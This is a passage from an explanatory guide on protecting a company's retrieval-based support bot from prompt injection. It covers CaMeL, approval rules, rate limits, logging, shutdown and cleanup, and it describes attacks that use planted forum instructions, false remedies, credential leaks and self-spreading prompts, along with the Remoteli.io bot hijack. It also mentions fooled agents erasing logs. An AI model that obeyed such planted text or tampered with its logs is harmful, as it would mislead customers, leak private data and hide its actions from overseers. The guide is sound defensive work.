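Only the action selector completely prevents outsiders' text from influencing the wording of replies. It may be a good choice for common questions, since the company can write careful answers in advance. It defeats the purpose of RAG for all other questions, including those about unfamiliar faults that customers discuss in the forum before the manuals cover them.

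### CaMeL and the labels it attaches to data

CaMeL, which Supabase recommended to companies that run the whole system themselves, combines the last two planning ideas with rules on where data may go. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". These capabilities are labels that record where a piece of data came from and who may receive it, and they are related to the ones Hardy proposed for the confused compiler.

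When someone asks a question, a privileged model turns the request into a short program without reading any retrieved documents. For the help bot, the program might search the wiki and the forum, have a second model extract a remedy, and then post that remedy in the thread. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a security policy before each tool call.

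When several pieces of data contribute to a result, the result inherits their restrictions. If $R(u_i)$ is the set of people who may read input $u_i$, the permitted readers of a result $v$ made from $n$ inputs are

$$R(v)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}R(u_i)$$

If the quarantined model reads a public manual page and a wiki note that only the employee and the contractor may see, its answer can go only to those two people. If a customer can read the thread, a policy that checks readers will block the post, whatever instructions the model read in the forum or the wiki.

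The policy will also block the post if the remedy came entirely from the manual, because the interpreter can't determine which input the quarantined model used. Checking every reader's permissions before the search avoids this, and CaMeL's labels would then be a second safeguard if the search returns something it shouldn't.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Both figures are from 2025, and the gap might be smaller or larger with newer models.

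Tasks are particularly difficult when the next step depends on a document's contents, because the privileged model has to write the program without reading the document. Support questions can easily be like this, since a manual page may direct readers to a different page for each version of the printer's firmware. The programmer would have to anticipate this branching or ask the customer to start again with a new question.

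CaMeL's guarantee also covers only the flows of data and actions that its policy addresses. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the content of a text, such as an injected instruction that makes a summary misleading. A false remedy in a forum post could therefore pass through CaMeL with all its labels correct. CaMeL's success against Bhatt and colleagues' email attack would depend on whether a product's policy checks the recipient's right to the information as well as the asker's.

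Someone also has to write and maintain the policy. If it is too strict, the bot refuses to give harmless answers or asks for permission so often that employees may start granting it without checking the requests.

### Which posts a person should approve

Human approval is attractive for the help bot because the bot can still use all its sources. An employee can read a draft based on the wiki and the forum, remove the hospital's name and send the rest. But the customer waits longer, and the company pays for the employee's time.

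Having an employee approve every reply would be a poor use of their time. Suppose 1 reply in 5,000 is the result of an attack, and the employee spends 30 seconds on each draft. The company would pay for about 42 hours of reading for each manipulated reply, nearly all of it spent on harmless text. The employee would also get used to approving drafts. Supabase warns about buttons that approve all future requests.

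GitHub's project gives a small example of how warnings become routine. Several automated test reports on the July code change carried the same notice that the firewall had blocked six domains. All six belonged to Google and were apparently part of a browser's normal background traffic. A reader who has seen that notice several times has little reason to read the next one closely.

GitHub (2026) has tried to reduce the number of requests that users must decide on with Copilot's assisted permissions. When Copilot wants to run a command, open a web address or access a file path, a language model evaluates the request. Requests it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. This should leave users more attention for unusual requests, but an attacker may be able to word a request so that the model classifies it as safe.

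Fixed rules are better for choosing which of the help bot's posts need approval, because an injected instruction can't change them. The posting program could hold any reply that draws on a document some readers aren't allowed to open, includes a link outside the permitted list, or would go to more than one thread. Orders for parts should always wait for an employee's approval. A reply based only on the public manuals can usually go out at once.

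If these rules caught 5% of 300 replies a day, employees would review 15 drafts, few enough to read properly. The rules would still miss some manipulated replies. For example, a reply that repeats a false remedy from an approved forum thread might contain no link or private information. The program would post it without review unless the company also held replies that rely on forum posts alone.

The approval screen should show the complete text as customers will see it, along with the thread, who can read it, and the passages the model used. The reviewer also needs to know enough about the subject to judge the reply. A support manager may recognise a hospital's name but miss a dangerous instruction about a printer's power supply, which a technician would catch.

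## Rate limits, logs and shutting the bot off

On September 15, 2022, Twitter users hijacked a bot run by Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer tweets with general remarks about the benefits of remote work. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), a few users found they could make it repeat ridiculous phrases. Hundreds of others then tried the same thing, and the bot shut down. Simon Willison recorded one reply in which the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work.

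Most of these replies were jokes at the company's expense. One alone would have done little damage, but the harm grew as the bot posted more of them publicly under the company's name. A rate limit, which caps how many requests or posts a program allows in a given period or run, would not have prevented the first bad reply, but it would have reduced the number that followed.

### When bots read each other's posts

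Harmful posts can also multiply without many attackers if bots read one another's output. Researchers have studied self-spreading prompts, which make a model repeat the injected text in its output. Any bot that later retrieves that output receives the same instruction and may post it again, much as a computer worm copies itself between machines. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, security guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes a compromised fellow agent among the common causes of damaging actions.

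Whether such text spreads depends on how many new copies each copy produces. Suppose bots retrieve each copy 10 times and repeat it in 5% of cases. Each copy then produces half a new one on average, and the text stops spreading after about one further copy. If they retrieve each copy 40 times and still repeat it in 5% of cases, each copy produces two new ones on average, and the number of new copies doubles every round until something stops it.

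The printer company can break the loop by keeping the bot's replies out of the index and not letting it answer other bots. Agents that save notes for later runs need a similar safeguard. GitHub separates these notes by the trust level of the run that wrote them, so that instructions in strangers' text can't get into the memory of a more trusted run.

### What to limit

A single cap on questions would miss most of the ways a bot can do damage in bulk. The help bot could have several limits, with example values here:

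| Limit | Example | What it slows down | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per asker | 20 questions an hour | A customer trying many wordings | A customer with several accounts |
| Per thread | 3 replies in 10 minutes | Two bots answering each other | One bad reply in each of many threads |
| Per run | 3 searches and 1 post per question | A model stuck in a loop of tool calls | Many separate questions |
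| Documents retrieved | 50 different wiki pages per asker per day | Copying the wiki one question at a time | One page that contains a password |
| Posts overall | 1 a minute across all threads | A flood of posts | Bad replies at the normal pace |

The limit per asker is mainly there to slow trial and error. An attacker who doesn't know which wording will work has to try many, and OWASP's *Input threats* gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that would take about a week, which gives the operator time to notice. But many attacks need far fewer. Testers at Quarkslab got internal data out of a support assistant on attempt 131, which they would have reached in a little over two hours at that rate.

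If customers can ask questions without logging in, the program has to recognise them by network address or device, and both are easier to change than an account. OWASP also recommends a cap on total use, in case an attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts. For agents, it recommends caps on tool calls and outgoing requests, with tighter caps for agents that process untrusted content. The help bot is one of these because it processes forum posts.

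### The token bucket

The simplest cap on posts counts them by the clock, for example 60 an hour. A bot could then post 60 replies at the end of one hour and 60 more at the start of the next, so readers would get 120 within a couple of minutes. A token bucket avoids this. (These tokens are permits to post and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.)

The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and refills at a steady rate of $r$ tokens per minute. Each post uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, further posts have to wait. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost, so a quiet night doesn't build up a reserve for the morning. In any period of $T$ minutes, the bot can use at most the $b$ tokens that were there at the start and the $rT$ that arrive, which gives

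$$N(T) \le b + rT$$

where $N(T)$ is the number of posts. With $b = 5$, $r = 1$ and an attack that someone notices after two hours, the ceiling is $5 + 120 = 125$ posts.

A chat platform's own limit may be much looser. Slack's *Rate limits* generally allows apps to post one message per second in each channel, with short bursts above that. At one message per second, a bot would post 7,200 messages in a single channel in two hours.

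| Time until someone stops the bot | Ceiling with the token bucket | At one post a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 60 |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 900 |
| 2 hours | 125 | 7,200 |
| 16 hours (overnight) | 965 | 57,600 |

Faster detection helps as much as a tighter limit. If the company notices the attack after 15 minutes, it has at most 20 posts to clean up, few enough to check by hand. The ceiling holds only if all threads share one bucket. If each of 40 threads had its own bucket, the bot could post 5,000 times in two hours without exceeding any limit.

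These settings cause customers only small delays. A bot that writes 300 replies in an eight-hour day averages about 0.6 a minute, well under the refill rate. If ten customers ask at the same moment after a faulty update, five get answers immediately and the last waits five minutes.

### What a limit can't prevent

Even a limit of one post a day allows a post that discloses a password. OWASP says rate limits don't affect attacks that need only one try. To protect secrets, the company has to restrict what the bot can read and what its posting program will let through.

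Limits on the attacker's account also do little against a planted passage, because every attempt comes from an innocent customer whose question brings it up. If each retrieval has a probability $p$ of manipulating the answer, and the retrievals are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ retrievals is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an injected instruction has an independent 5% chance of working each time the bot retrieves it, the chance that it works at least once is 40% after 10 retrievals and 97% after 70. A help bot could easily retrieve a passage about a common fault 70 times in a week. No customer would come close to their personal rate limit, and the bot would be posting at its normal pace.

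Independence is a strong assumption. A rate of 5% might be an average over 20 planted passages, one of which always works while the rest never do. A given passage would then have a 5% chance of being the one that works, however often the bot retrieved it. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a milder version of this pattern. If the 5% is an average of this kind, 97% is probably too high. It is about right if the chance really is 5% each time, for example because customers' wording varies and the model's answers vary with it.

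Limiting how many times the bot can use each passage would reduce these attempts. The company could let the bot use an unreviewed forum post in 10 answers, then hold the post back until an employee has read it. In the example, that would keep the probability of a successful attack at 40% if the employee recognised the post as malicious. The limit would also direct employees' attention to the posts that reach the most customers.

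### Limits that GitHub and Slack have set

GitHub's Agentic Workflows limit what an agent may publish in one run. By default, an agent can post at most one comment, open one issue, hide five comments, write ten review comments on code and close ten pull requests. Teams can change these limits. GitHub says that without them, a fooled agent could overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests.

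These caps apply to each run, so they don't limit the total if outsiders can start runs. In a workflow that answers every new issue, someone who opens 200 issues gets 200 comments. GitHub also has a daily limit on AI credits, which can stop an agent from starting. GitHub's specification recommends monitoring and periodic review because an agent may still post plausible but inappropriate content within the limits.

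Slack limits how often apps can read messages as well as post them. *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) covers the two functions that apps use to read a channel's history and a thread's replies. Since May 29, 2025, new commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved for its Marketplace can make only one such request a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. The same limits apply when a customer newly installs an older unapproved app.

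Slack set the limit because unvetted apps could use these functions to copy large amounts of private conversation. An affected app can read at most 21,600 messages a day from a channel's history. An app that a company builds for itself can still make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, so it could copy 50,000 messages in one minute, which would take an affected app more than two days.

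Security may not be Slack's only motive. Its new terms also allowed apps to be sold only through the Marketplace, and it promoted its own search service as an alternative to downloading messages. That service does have a security advantage, because an app can search current messages without keeping a copy that doesn't enforce private channel membership.

The 2025 restriction doesn't apply to the printer company's help bot if the company built the bot itself and runs it in its own Slack workspace. It also doesn't apply to installations that existed when it took effect. The company has to set its own limit on how much the bot can read. That limit should probably be much lower than 50,000 messages a minute, since the bot answers from only a few passages.

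### OWASP's advice on agency and consumption

OWASP treats rate limits as a secondary measure against excessive agency, its term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Its main advice is to remove whatever the task doesn't need. Logging and rate limits, in its words, "will not prevent" the problem, but they can limit the damage by giving the operator a better chance to notice unwanted actions before they add up. In OWASP's example, an assistant only needs to read email but uses a plugin that can also send it. A read-only plugin would stop theft by that route, whereas a limit on sending would only reduce the number of stolen messages.

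Rate limits are more central to OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption, where an application lets users use excessive computation. An attacker may exploit this to make the bot unavailable or leave its operator with a large bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends quotas for each source of requests, limits on input size, timeouts for resource-intensive operations and caps on queued and total actions.

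Counting requests doesn't measure cost well when one question can set off many model calls. Suppose the help bot normally makes two calls per question, but a planted instruction makes it loop through 200. An asker with a quota of 20 questions an hour could then cause 4,000 calls an hour. A cap of five calls per run would reduce that to 100. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Citadelo, which sells security tests, reports that OWASP's latest guidance calls for hard spending caps and automatic cut-offs for loops, since limits on requests aren't enough on their own.

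In OWASP's latest list of the ten main risks, from August 2026, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first because experts ranked it there. It would not have made the list on the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer clear cases become public. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't recognise them.

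The OWASP ranking combines expert opinion with a limited public record, so it is a poor measure of how likely an attack on a particular help bot is. The accompanying advice is more useful. Like GitHub's design, it assumes that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", in the words of the list's founder, Steve Wilson (OWASP, 2026).

### Logs that can explain an incident

When a customer reports that the help bot recommended a suspicious driver, the company needs to trace the reply to the passages the model received, and then to the people who wrote them, because the posted reply alone won't show where the advice came from.

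| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Question, asker, thread and time | Whether the asker attacked the bot or was an innocent customer |
| Passages retrieved, with their exact text, source address and author | Where an injected instruction or false remedy came from |
| Model version, system prompt and settings | Whether a recent change made the attack possible |
| Tool calls and their results | What else the bot read or changed |
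| Text the model proposed | What the attack tried to make the bot post |
| Text the program posted, with the post's address | What readers saw, and what the company has to delete |
| Decisions by filters and reviewers | Which check failed or worked |

Logging the exact text of the retrieved passages matters because the attacker can edit or delete the forum post after the attack, and a link to it would no longer show what the bot read. To avoid saving the same text with every answer, the company can store each version of a passage once and record that version's number in the log.

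The log needs separate entries for the text the model proposed and the text the program posted. If the model proposed a reply containing a password and the program removed the password before posting, readers never saw it, but the company still has an attack to investigate.

With these records, a team can trace a bad reply to the passages it drew on, then find other replies that used them. Suppose the reply about the driver drew on three passages, one of which was a forum post with an instruction in it. The team searches the log for every answer that used that post and finds 70, four of which recommended the driver. The team then knows which posts to remove and which customers to warn. Most of the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied don't show their owners which passages the chatbot retrieved, so those owners couldn't do this from the dashboard.

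Several programs should log the bot's activity, because a fooled agent may be able to remove evidence from any log it can edit. GitHub records internet destinations at the firewall, requests to the model at a proxy and tool calls at the gateway. OWASP recommends storing logs where the agent can't change them, in a form that reveals later tampering. It also warns against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of why it acted, because the model generates that reasoning like any other text. Investigators should rely on records of what the model received and did.

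Logs also create a privacy risk. If the bot retrieves the note that names the hospital, the log has a copy even when the program blocks the reply. The company should restrict who can read the log and delete old entries on a schedule, but pause deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

### When to stop the bot

OWASP advises operators to decide before launch what counts as an incident and how to respond. Otherwise, an employee who notices a problem outside office hours may lose time working out whether they have the authority to switch off a customer-facing service.

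Some signals justify an automatic stop, such as a reply that contains a known password or a decoy. A decoy could be a made-up password on a wiki page that no genuine answer would need. The posting program can hold the reply, block all further posts and alert an employee. If the decoy is unusual enough, false alarms should be very rare. In the earlier token bucket example, a stop within one minute would limit the bot to six posts.

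Weaker signals call for a closer look. If the bot reaches its posting limit, the cause may be an attack or a faulty update that has sent hundreds of customers to the help thread. The same unfamiliar link in several replies is more suspicious, as is a sudden rise in replies that filters reject. In these cases, the company can switch the bot to writing drafts for employees, so customers still get answers while someone checks the log. Customer complaints should go to the team that checks the log, because a reply that gives a false remedy may not trigger any automatic checks.

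If the bot shut down whenever a question looked like prompt injection, any customer could take it offline with one message. The program should therefore base automatic stops on what the bot tries to post or do. Where possible, it should pause only the affected thread or source.

The off switch has to work regardless of what the model outputs. Telling the bot in the chat to stop only adds text to its context. OWASP recommends stopping the agent through the systems around it, for example by ending its session and revoking its credentials. Disabling the write key of the help bot's posting program stops every reply at once. Employees should also empty the queue of waiting replies, or the program may send them when someone restores the key. They can test the shutdown before launch by starting a harmless run and timing how long it takes to stop.

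### Removing the passage, the posts and the exposed credentials

If a reply has exposed a password or an API key, the company should revoke it at once. Deleting the post is not enough, since someone may have copied the credential and the chat platform may have sent it out in email notifications. The team then issues a new credential and checks what anyone did with the old one after it was posted and before it was revoked. If the old one gave access to a database of support tickets, those tickets may have been exposed too.

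Before cleaning up, the team should save the logs, the planted passage and the replies. Then it can remove the passage, beginning with the forum, because the next nightly crawl will restore the passage if only the copy in the index is deleted. The program that builds the index should also block the post's address and the author's other posts until someone has reviewed them.

Other copies of the bad advice may remain. An employee may have pasted it into the wiki, and the bot may have saved an answer based on it for reuse. Even after the company cleans the index, a bad reply left in the thread can mislead the bot again, because the thread is part of its context.

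The company can find the bot's posts using the addresses in the log. A standard label identifying the bot on every reply also helps, and GitHub recommends such footers so that teams can find what a workflow has published. The company should completely delete any reply that contains private data. If a reply recommended a dangerous remedy, the company should replace it with a correction, since customers who have already followed the advice won't learn anything from a deleted message. It may also have to notify anyone whose data the bot disclosed, such as the hospital.

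The company can bring the bot back in stages once it has fixed whatever allowed the attack. In the driver case, it could first rerun the 70 logged questions with posting switched off and check that the passage no longer appears in any context. A single clean answer to each question wouldn't prove much, because a model may give different answers to the same input. The team could then let the bot write drafts for a few days before giving it a new write key.
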